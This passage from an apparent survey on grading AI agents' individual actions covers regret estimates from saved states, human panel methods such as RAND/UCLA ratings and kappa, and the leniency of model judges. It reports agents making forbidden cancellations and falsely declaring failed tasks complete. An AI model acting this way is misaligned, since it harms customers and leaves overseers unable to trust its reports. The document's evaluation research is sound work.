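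Saving the state need not take long. *Planarian* (2026), a system for saving and copying agents' state, ran the copying in parallel with the model's calls. In a test on coding tasks, most of the overhead fell within the time spent waiting for the model, even with a simpler method that copies everything.

But restoring a snapshot can't take back an email or restore a customer's patience. Meng and colleagues note that live services and irreversible actions require isolation or an emulator, and if an emulator is used, the grade depends on its accuracy. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) propose a model that starts from the run that actually happened and predicts only what a different action would have changed, keeping the environment's random events the same. They find this easier to learn than predicting a whole new run when the environment is harder to predict than the effects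 of the action. The prediction can still be wrong, and a grader can't check it because the original state no longer exists.

Even a perfect copy of the state can mislead the grader. Suppose the customer in the Friday example meant the later date. She means it in every copy, so booking that date succeeds almost every time and its regret is close to zero. Repeated continuation averages out the luck that comes after an action, but not facts that were already fixed and unknown to the agent. It would also pass the near-misses that Rabinovich and colleagues found, in which an agent skips a required check but its action happens to fit the facts. To grade the decision fairly, the grader would have to vary what the customer means across continuations, in line with what the agent could have known. The value that Meng and colleagues define averages over all the hidden facts consistent with the agent's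 history, but one saved state contains only one version of them.

### The same action in different hands

The value of an action depends on who continues the run. Lichess estimates the chance of winning from games between players rated 2300, who are far stronger than most of its users. A beginner in a position with an estimated 80% chance of winning may still lose most of the time.

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) tested this with teams of two chess engines, one strong and one weak. Before each move, a coin toss decided which engine would play. The weak engine imitated human players from around the 20th percentile. One of the strong engines looked two moves ahead and took into account who might play them. Its team scored 66.5% against a team whose strong engine was Leela, a top engine, although the engine itself scored only 14% against Leela in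 ordinary chess.

A strong engine rated the agent's moves slightly worse than Leela's, with an average loss of 1.37 points against 1.16. But the agent's weak partner lost 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner. A grader who computed regret assuming a strong player would have preferred Leela's moves, even though they were worse for this team.

The opposite error is also possible, where a sound action gets a low grade because the agent is too weak to follow through. Suppose a coding agent starts a proper repair that involves five files but usually fails to finish it, while a crude patch to one file often passes the tests. The repair has the lower value for this agent, even though a competent programmer would defend it. Continuing the run with a stronger agent as well can help, because an action that does badly only when the weak agent continues it was probably sound.

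The choice of alternatives matters as much. If nobody proposes the best action, the grader underestimates the regret and passes bad actions. The agent in the Friday example asks its customer only 10% of the time, so if the grader draws five candidate actions from that agent, there is a 59% chance that none of them is asking the customer. Booking the later date then looks like the best option. Taking candidates from several models helps, and so does always adding a few standard ones, such as asking the user or looking something up.

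Poor alternatives also make the action look better than it is. Of 20,000 alternatives that Li and colleagues logged, 12% were invalid from the start, and almost any action looks good compared with a command that can't run. Meng and colleagues choose the alternative from the prefix alone, without looking at the agent's action or how either run ended. Otherwise the standard could shift with the action, and a bad decision could look good because the proposer had picked something worse.

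### Cheaper comparisons

A judge can compare candidate actions without running any of them. In *Supervising the search process produces reliable and generalizable information-seeking agents*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2025) sampled several possible next actions for a search agent and had GPT-4o rank them by three criteria. If the agent already had enough information, answering ranked above searching. Otherwise, precise and relevant queries ranked above vague ones, and new queries above repetitions. A smaller judge trained on these rankings agreed with human judgements 85.8% of the time on medical exam questions.

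Xiong and colleagues also trained a judge on labels from repeated continuation, and it did worse than the judge trained on rankings. On 2WikiMultihopQA, a set of questions that require linking facts, agents guided by this judge scored 49.6% on F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, compared with 57.9% for the judge trained on rankings and 55.6% for one trained only on final answers. Xiong and colleagues explain that an agent can often answer from memory, so the run succeeds even after a useless search, and the search is credited for an answer it did nothing to produce.

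A ranking orders the candidates but doesn't show how many are acceptable, which may be all of them or none. Adding candidates doesn't always help. The agent answered 72.8% of the medical questions correctly when the judge chose each next action from 15 candidates, but 71.2% when it chose from 20. Xiong and colleagues suspect that a larger pool is more likely to contain a bad action that the judge overrates.

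Another shortcut is to run each alternative for only one exchange. Gong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents*, train agents that negotiate and settle conflicts in conversation. For each message the agent writes, one model proposes a shorter version and another proposes a different strategy. A simulated partner replies once to each of the three messages. The method measures how much each exchange raises the probability that a language model assigns to the text of the agent's goal, and divides this by the length of the message. It uses the eligible revision with the highest result to guide training.

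The trained agent reached its goals more often than the original, with an average score of 5.61 compared with 4.33, and used slightly fewer words. But Gong and colleagues describe the measure as a proxy that can miss later consequences. A brief promise may get a friendly reply and still leave the agreement unclear. In the airline case, a customer would probably reply more warmly to a forbidden cancellation than to a refusal, so a grader that looked only one reply ahead would score the cancellation higher. The method also can't score an action that ends the conversation, because no reply follows.

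The option that takes the least work is a judge that only imagines the alternatives and their results. *Hallucinations on the Board* gives reason to doubt such judges. Language models commented on 265 chess moves, 41 of which the chess engine Stockfish rated as mistakes or blunders. Without access to an engine, GPT-5.4 criticized 39 moves, but only 5 of them were among the 41, about what random guessing would achieve. Claude Opus 4.7 criticized 40 and was right about 9. With an engine to consult, GPT-5.4 caught all 41 and wrongly criticized only 2 others. This improvement shows that the model can use an engine's verdict, but not that it got better at judging moves itself. Models may foresee the consequences of a customer-service reply more easily than those of a chess move, but a plausible account of what would have happened is weak evidence until someone tests it.

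### The choice of comparison point

Regret compares an action with the best alternative, but other comparisons can reverse the verdict. In the Friday example, booking the later date is 35 points worse than asking the customer, but 60 points better than ending the conversation and 1.5 points better than the agent's average action in that state. The comparison with the average, called the advantage, is common in training. *Back to the Definition* (2026) describes it as the benefit of an action compared with the average effect of all actions in the state.

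The advantage is useful for improving an agent step by step, but it is a poor test of whether an action is acceptable because it depends on the agent's habits. An agent that usually guesses gets a positive score for a slightly better guess. If the same agent learned to ask most of the time, the same booking would score well below zero. Comparing with inaction has a similar weakness, since almost any attempt beats giving up. Asking the user is a better comparison when the request is ambiguous and answering would be little trouble for the user, but a grader that always used it would penalize agents for settling trivial details themselves.

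An action can have a high value and still be forbidden, whatever the comparison point. Suppose a run counts as a success if the customer who wants to cancel her uninsured economy ticket gets what she asked for. Cancelling then has the highest value and no regret, while refusing has a large regret, so the grader passes the forbidden cancellation and fails the correct refusal. Checking whether the agent's own action was authorised fixes only the first error. To fix the second, the grader must also remove forbidden actions from the alternatives before it looks for the best value.

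Meng and colleagues separate rule-breaking from value differently, by subtracting penalties when an agent makes unsupported claims or tries to read data reserved for the evaluator. A large enough gain can still outweigh a penalty, just as high marks on other criteria can outweigh a broken prohibition in an averaged rubric.

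## How human graders decide, and how far they agree

Researchers usually test a model judge by comparing its verdicts with those of human graders. But the graders have no list of acceptable actions either, and they often disagree. Doctors have dealt with this problem for decades, because they regularly choose between several defensible treatments without an answer key.

### The appropriateness method

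In the mid-1980s, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) wanted to measure how often doctors performed procedures that patients didn't need, or failed to perform ones they did. Clinical trials rarely cover every kind of patient a doctor sees, so the researchers had panels of experts combine the evidence with their own judgement. Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues (2001), in *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual*, count a procedure as appropriate if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms by a wide enough margin to make it worth doing, leaving cost aside. The method has four steps:

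1. Researchers review the evidence and list the types of patient who might have the procedure, defined by symptoms, history and test results. Lists have ranged from about 200 types to over 3,000.
2. Each panellist, working alone, rates the procedure for every type from 1 (the harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the reverse).
3. The panel meets for a day or two. Panellists see their own ratings next to everyone else's and discuss the differences.
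4. Each panellist rates every type again. Nobody has to agree with the others.

A median of 7 to 9 makes the procedure appropriate for that type of patient, 4 to 6 makes it uncertain, and 1 to 3 makes it inappropriate. But if the panel disagrees, the procedure is uncertain whatever the median. Under the most common rule, a panel of nine disagrees when at least three members give ratings of 1 to 3 and at least three give ratings of 7 to 9.

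Suppose nine airline supervisors rate the offer of another flight to the customer who can't cancel. If their ratings are 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9, the median is 7 and the offer is classed as appropriate. If they are 2, 3, 3, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9, the median is still 7, but the offer is classed as uncertain because three supervisors rate it as a bad idea. A majority vote would approve the offer in both cases, since six of the nine favour it each time.

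The discussion is meant to separate real disagreement from fatigue and misunderstanding. Sometimes panellists have different patients in mind. One panel on heart surgery put patients with negative or inconclusive stress tests in a single category, then split it after finding that its members thought differently about the two groups. Graders of agents can have the same problem if, for example, one assumes the customer has already heard the cancellation policy and another assumes she hasn't.

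In an optional third round, panellists rate whether an appropriate procedure is also necessary, meaning that it would be wrong not to offer it. An appropriate action belongs to *A(s)*, but other actions may be acceptable too. A grader that fails every action except the reference treats the reference as necessary, though it is often only appropriate.

### What the panels' results depend on

The main criticism of the method is that another panel might give different answers. *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse of Medical Procedures* (Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues, 1998) tested this by having three separate panels of nine rate the same cases. The panels agreed in 94% to 96% of cases on whether heart surgery was inappropriate, but in only 70% to 88% on hysterectomy.

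Agreement figures for heart surgery were high, but when Shekelle and colleagues applied each panel's criteria to real patients, the share of operations classed as inappropriate varied by 100%, which would mean that one panel's share was twice another's. They concluded that the criteria may help to compare groups of patients but should not decide an individual's care on their own. The same caution makes sense for agents, since a panel's labels could rank two agents correctly and still be wrong about many single actions.

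Fitch and colleagues report that doctors who perform a procedure rate it highest and primary care doctors rate it lowest, so they recommend panels with several specialties. They also suspect the method is less reliable where the evidence is weak, as it was for hysterectomy.

Some evidence suggests that the ratings are right as well as repeatable. A panel rated an operation on the neck arteries in 1984, when only one randomised trial existed. Six later trials confirmed the ratings for 44 types of patient and refuted none. Those 44 types accounted for only about 30% of the operations performed, so most of the panel's judgements remained untested.

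### Kappa

The raw rate of agreement can mislead, because two graders who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time without looking. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the share of cases on which the graders agree, and *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree by chance if each assigned their usual mix of verdicts at random.

Suppose two graders each accept 90% of actions. By chance, they would both accept 81% and both reject 1%, so the agreement expected by chance, *pₑ*, is 82%. If they agree on 91%, kappa is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. If each accepted half of the actions, *pₑ* would be 50%, and the same 91% agreement would give a kappa of 0.82.

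Shekelle and colleagues' results show the same effect. Their panels agreed on about 95% of cases when deciding whether heart surgery was inappropriate, with a kappa of 0.52, and on about 92% when deciding whether it was necessary, with a higher kappa of 0.83. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives about 90% for the first question and 55% for the second.

Kappa measures only whether graders agree, so two people who misread a policy in the same way will have a high kappa even though both are wrong.

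### Partial credit for unpopular answers

Script concordance tests, which medical schools use to assess reasoning under uncertainty, take a different approach to disagreement. Each question describes a patient, suggests an option and adds a new fact. For example, a doctor considering a scan for a suspected blood clot in the lung learns that the patient's kidneys are slightly impaired, which makes the scan's contrast dye riskier. The student rates how this changes the case for the scan, from −2 (strongly contraindicated) to +2 (strongly indicated).

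Experienced doctors answer the same questions individually, and the scoring key is the distribution of their answers. An answer earns the number of panellists who chose it divided by the number who chose the commonest answer. *Online clinical reasoning assessment with the Script Concordance test* gives an example with ten panellists:

| Answer | Panellists | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 6 | 6/6 = 1 |
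| +2 | 3 | 3/6 = 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| −1 or −2 | 0 | 0 |

*Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) reports that questions on which panellists disagree somewhat are better at detecting differences in clinical experience, although very wide disagreement is just noise. In an ordinary multiple-choice exam, by contrast, a question that divides the experts is a bad question. The paper recommends 10 to 20 panellists, and at least 15 for important exams. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* compiles 750 script concordance questions to test language models against panels of doctors.

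Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013), in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*, argue against this scoring method and found logical inconsistencies in its key. One such inconsistency arises if half the panel chooses −1 and half chooses +1, because these opposite answers both earn full credit while the 0 between them earns nothing. They also reanalysed an earlier test and found that a student who answered 0 to every question would have outscored most of the students who used the scale as intended. Studies of the tests' reliability had generally not accounted for how much the key would change with another panel, or with the same panel on another day.

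The scoring has a further problem if the aim is to identify acceptable actions, because it measures how many experts put an action first, while membership of *A(s)* depends on how many would defend it. Suppose ten supervisors each choose one reply to the airline customer: six refuse and explain, three offer another flight, and one asks her a question. The question earns 0.17, but it isn't one-sixth as acceptable as the refusal. All ten supervisors might have considered it a good reply, even though nine preferred another.

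### Two annotators for 8,509 steps

AgentProcessBench, a dataset by Fan and colleagues, applies human grading to agents on a large scale. Five models attempted the same 50 tasks from each of four benchmarks, which gave 1,000 runs with 8,509 steps to label. The annotators had at least a bachelor's degree in computer science and a year's experience with language models, and had passed a test.

The three labels, described earlier, are effective (+1), neutral (0) and harmful (−1). The neutral label covers steps whose effect is unclear as well as those that achieve little, such as opening a valid web address that returns an error. It therefore has the same ambiguity as a 5 on the medical scale, which can mean either that harms and benefits are equal or that the rater can't tell.

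Steps that depend on an uncorrected mistake also count as harmful, so an agent that misreads a booking date and then correctly applies the 24-hour rule to the wrong date gets −1 for both steps. With this scoring, annotators don't have to argue about how much credit a sensible step deserves when it rests on a mistake. It may also raise measured agreement, because two annotators who agree on one error will usually agree on the steps that follow from it.

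Two annotators labelled each run independently, then settled their differences by discussion. Before the discussion, they agreed on 89.1% of steps. Their kappa was 0.767, which implies that they would have agreed on about 53% of steps by chance. People agree about as well on whole runs. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed 88.4% of the time on whether a phone agent had succeeded. Successes and failures were almost equally common, so this also corresponds to a kappa of about 0.77.

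### The effect of showing annotators a model's answer

In Fan and colleagues' pilot studies, people struggled with the more complex tasks, so each annotator saw the official solution and the labels suggested by DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Annotators were told to check every step independently. Still, if both annotators are unsure and see the same suggestion, both may accept it, and their agreement is then weak evidence that the label is correct.

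The final labels matched each model's suggestions on only 66.9% to 72.1% of steps, so the annotators often overruled the models. A separate group labeled 100 of the runs without model suggestions, and its labels matched the original ones on 84.06% of steps. Fan and colleagues conclude that the suggestions probably made the work easier without introducing much bias.

That is plausible, but the check can't establish it. The 89.1% is the agreement between two individuals who saw the same suggestions, while the 84.06% is the agreement between a new group and labels that had already gone through discussion. The five-point gap could come from the suggestions, from the difficulty of working without them, or from differences between the groups. A more direct test would be to give some annotators the suggestions and others none, then compare agreement within each group.

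The same question arises wherever a model drafts the labels. For *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of failed coding runs, Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels with supporting evidence, and two people reviewed each run. Their agreement was high (kappas from 0.78 to 0.94), but both reviewers had the same draft.

### How 20 models compared with the annotators

Fan and colleagues then had 20 models label the steps. Step accuracy is the share of steps on which a model gives the human label. First-error accuracy is the share of runs in which it puts the first harmful step in the same place as the annotators, or agrees that there is none. These are the results for six of the models:

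| Model | Step accuracy | First-error accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, thinking | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5, thinking | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.4% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.4% | 42.1% |

Based on the published averages, a grader that labelled every step effective would score about 63% on step accuracy, and eight of the 20 models scored lower. The best model scored 81.6%, close to the 84.06% that people achieved without suggestions, although the people labelled only a sample of the runs. Some of the model's remaining "errors" may therefore be steps on which competent people would also disagree with the official label.

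Finding the first error is harder because only one step is the right answer. A model that flags step 5 instead of step 4 loses a single step in step accuracy but the whole run in first-error accuracy. On the longest quarter of runs, step accuracy fell by 4 to 13 points and first-error accuracy fell by 11 to 22.

Fan and colleagues examined the errors of two models, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. Both used the positive label too often, Qwen more than Gemini, and frequently marked neutral steps as effective. The neutral label is hard to apply because another search can be harmless exploration (0), a redundant repetition (−1) or a necessary part of a thorough search (+1). Models also made the opposite mistake, marking correct steps as wrong because of constraints that didn't exist.

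Some labels reflect conventions that a judge has to know. For example, an agent's opening greeting gets +1 under the instructions given to the models. When Fan and colleagues trained a model on 800 of the runs, its step accuracy on the other 200 rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. The labels are evidently consistent enough to learn, but the model may have learned the annotators' conventions as well as better judgement.

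### Agreement depends on the question

People agree more on broad questions than on detailed ones. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), two people sorted 90 excerpts from agents' runs by type of action. Their kappa was 0.814 for broad categories and 0.436 for finer ones. For *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students labelled 50 unsafe runs. They matched the final labels 80% to 88% of the time on the source of the risk and on the harm, but only 60% to 72% on how the agent had failed.

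High agreement figures sometimes come from removing the difficult cases first. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.84 among three people who judged whether 2,264 computer actions served the user's task, after another annotator had removed uninformative steps such as waiting or clicking on empty space. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators looked for the decisive error in each run and reached a kappa of 0.91 on τ²-bench, but that figure covers only the runs kept in the dataset, on which at least two of them had chosen the same step.

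Careful reading doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, an annotator with a software background looked for the decisive step in 40 coding runs without knowing how they had ended. The annotator avoided flagging successful runs. But at most of the steps they picked in the other runs, the agent's chance of success, measured by experiment, had already fallen or did not change. The study used only one annotator, so the result may not hold for others.

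### What a disagreement can mean

Two graders may disagree because one of them was careless. A second look usually resolves this, and a grader who reverses a verdict after rereading the same evidence probably made a slip the first time.

Other disagreements come from missing or unclear information. The 26 panellists who answered a draft concordance test in urology pointed out confusing or irrelevant questions, and the researchers dropped 18 of them. For *ESTES recommendations for the treatment of polytrauma*, a set of European guidelines on severe injuries, delegates rated each recommendation and reported whether they could apply it where they worked. This helped the organisers distinguish medical objections from local obstacles. Graders of agent actions could similarly note which facts they assumed.

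If graders disagree after carefully reading the same facts, they may have different standards. One supervisor may think an agent should always offer an alternative flight while another considers it pushy, and more evidence about the booking won't settle their disagreement.

Forcing graders to choose one verdict can also make them appear to disagree more than they do. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) separates three influences on human verdicts: what each rater considers reasonable, lapses of attention, and how raters choose when they consider more than one answer reasonable. Suppose 40% of graders would only accept an action, 10% would only reject it, and 50% consider either verdict reasonable. If one in five of this last group chooses "accept", they add 10% to the 40%, and the verdicts split evenly even though 90% of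 graders consider acceptance reasonable.

This can lead researchers to choose the wrong judge, because a model may resolve such ties differently from people. Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges of toxic comments. The judge selected by the usual methods performed 34% worse than the one selected by allowing for several reasonable answers. They propose letting raters mark every answer they consider reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option with clear instructions on when to use it.

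### Voting, discussing or keeping the spread

Majority voting corrects careless mistakes but handles unusual, acceptable actions badly. If three graders each make a random mistake 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if 40% of qualified graders would accept an unusual action, a panel of three passes it 35% of the time and a panel of nine only 27%, so adding graders makes the panel more likely to wrongly reject it.

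Discussion can correct this if the minority has noticed something that the others missed. It can also give the most confident person too much influence. Fitch and colleagues advise the moderator to draw out quieter members and not to ask a lone dissenter directly why they disagree. People can also keep an unpopular opinion more easily if everyone rates again individually. When annotators must instead reach a consensus, as in AgentProcessBench, readers can't tell from the final label whether they agreed immediately or only after a long argument.

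Researchers can instead keep the spread of opinion as the label, for example by recording that six of ten graders accepted the action. They can then check whether a judge is unsure about the same actions as people. But this takes more graders. With two, the only possible acceptance rates are 0%, 50% and 100%, and even with ten, a 60% rate has a standard error of 15 percentage points. The spread also includes any careless mistakes, which a vote or discussion might have removed.

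The appropriateness method combines discussion with a record of how much the ratings vary, and it labels disputed cases "uncertain". A dataset of agent actions could do the same by keeping each grader's verdicts from before and after discussion. Researchers could then score a model judge on the actions people agreed on and report its verdicts on the disputed ones separately, without counting either verdict as an error.

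## Which kinds of action model judges let through

Most model judges accept too many bad actions. On AgentProcessBench, for example, models over-used the positive label when grading steps. But one overall false-accept rate can hide large differences between kinds of action, since a judge might catch every bad refund and miss every pointless search. A fair comparison requires testing the same judge on many kinds of fault with the same instructions. Most studies examine only one kind, so a difference between the results for two kinds may only reflect a difference between the judges.

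Mohammadi's simulated refund desk comes closest to a fair comparison. As described earlier, Qwen2.5-14B caught every fault of the four types below when told to check each step. Its results were less even when it saw the same steps but had instructions to judge the reply:

| Planted fault | Kind of action | Flagged when told to judge the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Refund without an eligibility check | Write | 50 of 50 |
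| Refund of the wrong amount | Write | 50 of 50 |
| Policy look-up for an invented product code | Read | 32 of 50 |
| Order looked up again instead of the policy | Read | 6 of 50 |

The model caught every faulty write but only 38 of the 100 faulty reads. That may be reasonable, because a wrong refund costs money and a wasted look-up does almost no harm. But the test covered only one small model and one scripted procedure, and the difference disappeared when the instructions changed.

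### Forbidden writes

Judges did much worse on forbidden writes in Im's study, the source of the cancelled booking. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini served simulated customers in 50 airline and 40 retail tasks from τ²-bench. Each model attempted every task three times under each of four conditions, one without safeguards and three with added checks before a write. Four graders scored the resulting 2,160 runs:

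- **The benchmark's own scoring** compares the final database and the agent's actions with a stored answer.
- **The judge**, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the conversation and the tool calls, but sees neither the stored answer nor the company's policy.
- **The judge with the policy** is the same model with the full policy document in its prompt.
- **The write check** is a simple rule that compares whether the stored answer contains a write with whether the agent made one.

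The judge agreed with the benchmark on only 56.2% of runs. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the benchmark failed, and failed only 17 that the benchmark passed. Random variation explains little of this disagreement, because the judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it graded the same run twice.

The benchmark can be wrong too, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 runs without seeing any grader's verdict. They assessed separately whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it followed the policy, and whether it was right to write or to hold back. Based on their request-handling labels, weighted to represent all the runs, the judge wrongly passed an estimated 39.9% of all runs and wrongly failed 1.8%. About 43% of all runs were failures, so the judge's false-accept rate was about 92% and its false-reject rate about 3%.

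The two annotators confirmed 11 forbidden writes, and the judge passed all 11, with or without the policy. It had read shortened transcripts, so Im repeated the test on the 120 runs with full transcripts and added two stronger models:

| Grader | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Other wrong write decisions passed (of 42) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 37 | 1 |
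| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 35 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 30 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 33 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 13 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 2 | 40 |
| Write check | 0 | 29 | 2 |
| Benchmark's own scoring | 0 | 13 | 9 |

Subtracting the forbidden writes from the published totals leaves the other wrong decisions, which are mostly missing writes and writes with the wrong content or timing. GPT-4.1 mini passed nearly all of these too, so it was not lenient only toward forbidden writes. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 55% of the forbidden writes and 31% of the other errors, but with only 11 forbidden writes this difference could easily be chance. The 95% interval for 6 out of 11 is 23% to 83%, and even for 11 out of 11 it extends down to 72%.

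Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the policy made it stricter but worse at telling good runs from bad. Without the policy, it failed 64% of the runs with a wrong write decision and 20% of the correct ones, a gap of 44 points. With the policy, it caught every forbidden write and failed 96% of the runs with a wrong write decision, but it also failed 73% of the correct ones (40 of 55), which narrowed the gap to 23 points.

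However, some of those 40 verdicts may reflect a different standard. The annotators initially agreed only 65% of the time on whether a run followed the policy. They then adopted the rule that a run complies if its final state does, even if the agent made missteps and corrected them along the way. A judge that applies the policy literally could fail such a run because the agent skipped a look-up, as Rabinovich and colleagues' detector would.

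The write check's perfect score on forbidden writes follows from the definitions. Im counted a write as forbidden only if the stored answer contained no write and the annotators judged the agent's decision wrong, and the check flags every run in which the agent writes and the stored answer does not. The check failed only 2 of the 55 correct runs, which is more informative than the perfect score, but it missed 25 runs in which the agent made an expected write with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

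The only information the check needs about the right answer is whether the task calls for a write. Im suggests that a company could specify this for each type of request. But a request to cancel a flight calls for a write only if the policy allows the cancellation. For requests like this, someone has to do most of the work of grading before the check can run, by applying the policy to the booking.

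Mohammadi's small judge caught every bad refund, while GPT-4.1 passed almost every forbidden write. The refund desk has a short procedure with a fixed order, and the judge had that procedure in its prompt, so a missing check is easy to spot. By contrast, the airline's rules depend on the fare, the time of booking and the reason for the request. How easily a judge can tell that an action breaks a rule probably matters more than whether the action is a write.

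### Wrong arguments

An agent can choose the right tool but give it the wrong values, such as another customer's booking number. The call looks normal, so the judge has to compare the values with earlier messages and tool results.

A judge may catch such an error but misdescribe it. When told to check each step, Mohammadi's judge classified 35 of the 50 look-ups for invented product codes as wrong-tool errors. A developer who trusted that label might rewrite the instructions for choosing tools instead of getting the agent to copy product codes correctly.

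When an agent works on a computer screen, it often enters a wrong value by clicking the wrong thing. In OSReward, Sun and colleagues found that, across 284 especially difficult runs, judges caught planning errors more easily than faulty actions, and misreadings of the screen least easily. A bad plan is visible in the agent's written reasoning. But if the agent writes that it is selecting 3 May and then clicks 4 May, only the screenshot or the coordinates reveal the mistake. The judges gave verdicts on whole runs, some of which contained several types of error, so the result doesn't show that they noticed any particular click.

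### Exploratory, repeated and useless steps

*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* separates useful actions from useless ones in ALFWorld, the text-based household game. A milestone action achieves a subgoal, such as heating a mug. A no-effect action leaves the environment unchanged and either repeats earlier behaviour or produces a message that the command didn't work. Everything else is "other", including a first look around a room, which changes nothing but may reveal something.

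Jev scored the actions in 462 runs from 0 to 1 with the whole run in view. These are its average scores for two different questions:

| Question | Milestone | Other | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the action help towards the goal? | 0.659 | 0.440 | 0.298 |
| Will the task succeed after this action? | 0.632 | 0.604 | 0.577 |

Asking judges about success gave useful and useless actions nearly the same score, because every action in a run shares the same ending. A judge that passes a useless step may therefore have been asked the wrong question. All six judges in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* separated milestones from no-effect actions better when asked whether the action helped. A small model trained on Jev's answers to that question completed 82.9% of the tasks, compared with 69.3% for one trained on the answers about success.

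Judges had more trouble picking out no-effect actions than useful ones. If a run has three no-effect actions, for example, *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* measures how many of them are missing from the judge's three lowest scores. Depending on the judge, 51% to 81% were missing. When milestones were compared with the highest scores in the same way, 37% to 54% were missing. The two ranges are not directly comparable, because random scores would miss more of whichever kind is rarer. In a 20-step run, random scores would miss on average 85% of three no-effect actions but only 70% of six milestones.

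Exact repetition is easier to catch. In one run the agent looked around twice in a row, and Jev gave the first look 0.47 and the second 0.25 without seeing any later step. Jev had more difficulty with the agent that put a mug away before heating it. It gave that action 0.79, and raised the score to 0.90 when it could also see the result, which confirmed that the mug was in the cabinet but not that putting it there was the right thing to do.

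Sun and colleagues found a similar contrast when judges rated successful computer-use runs for efficiency and for how well the actions matched the request. Their measure averages the share of correct ratings across the levels of each scale. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 68.7% on efficiency, compared with 33% for always giving the same rating, but 52.9% on matching the request, compared with 50%. Judges tended to give the top rating for matching the request almost regardless of the run. So a judge may recognise wasted steps when asked about efficiency and still miss an action that does something the user didn't want.

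### Declarations that the task is done

An agent usually ends a run by declaring the task done. This declaration is also an action, and it is unacceptable if the task isn't finished. OSReward grades whole runs, but the verdict on a run usually matches the verdict on this last action.

Three people labelled each of the 1,019 runs in OSReward, and two senior reviewers settled their disagreements. The 27 judges saw the agent's reasoning and actions for every step and the last five screenshots. Every judge's most common error was accepting an incomplete task, which made up two-thirds of all errors. Overall, the judges made three false accepts for each false reject, while the strongest judges made about two. Part of this imbalance comes from the mix of 579 failures and 440 successes, since a judge with equal error rates on both would produce 1.3 false accepts for each false reject.

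The same ratio may not hold for actions in the middle of a run. A judge that accepts an unfinished task may have judged every earlier click correctly and missed only that the last one never took effect. The finding about declarations still applies to single actions, and the evidence about which parts of the record judges rely on may also apply.

How often agents falsely claim success varies by setting. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* examined 1,730 failed runs on τ²-bench. The agent claimed success in 45% of the airline failures and 47% of the retail failures, but in only 3% of the telecom failures, where the customer also operates the phone and can see whether a fix has worked. Judges rated tasks 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete on a scale from 0 to 1 when a message contained phrases such as "successfully" or "has been processed", whether or not the task was complete.

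An early stop is easier to spot when the agent's reply is obviously unfinished. When told to check each step, Mohammadi's judge caught 44 of 50 planted early stops, which end with a holding message. In the seven real early stops that it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply that read like a solution.

### Faults that span several turns

Some actions look acceptable unless the judge compares them with something said earlier. Suppose a customer has a latte in her cart, says she has just realised she is allergic to dairy, and asks the agent to confirm the order anyway. A polite confirmation looks fine to a judge that doesn't connect the allergy with the latte.

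*Catching One in Five* studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. People reviewed its conversations in detail and compared the defects they found with those caught by the company's automated check, which includes a model judge. The paper summarises the judge's performance like this:

| Defect | What a grader has to compare | How often the judge catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented statistic, or a reply in the wrong language | One turn | Medium |
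| Invented price or total | The reply and the cart | Low |
| Items in the cart that the customer didn't order | Several turns | Low |
| Order placed without clear consent, or clear consent ignored | Several turns | Very low |
| Losing track of which order the customer means | The whole conversation | Almost never |

These are qualitative ratings, not measured rates, and the counts are small. In one batch, the check caught 2 of 9 recurring problems. In a batch of 100 conversations, it marked none of them as failing, although people confirmed 23 defects.

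In its written notes, the judge reported a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 concerned the cart or order confirmation, and most of those faults span several turns. But the judge could score only how well the agent understood the customer's intent, matched the brand's voice and personalised the service. It filed 113 of the 114 notes under brand voice. None of them blocked a release, because the check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

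The company's system let through faults that had often appeared in its judge's notes. Nobody compared those notes with human labels, so some may have been false alarms. The test conversations also contained more complicated orders than ordinary traffic would. People miss defects too. When two annotators independently reviewed 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and they agreed on only 8.

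### Why judges are lenient

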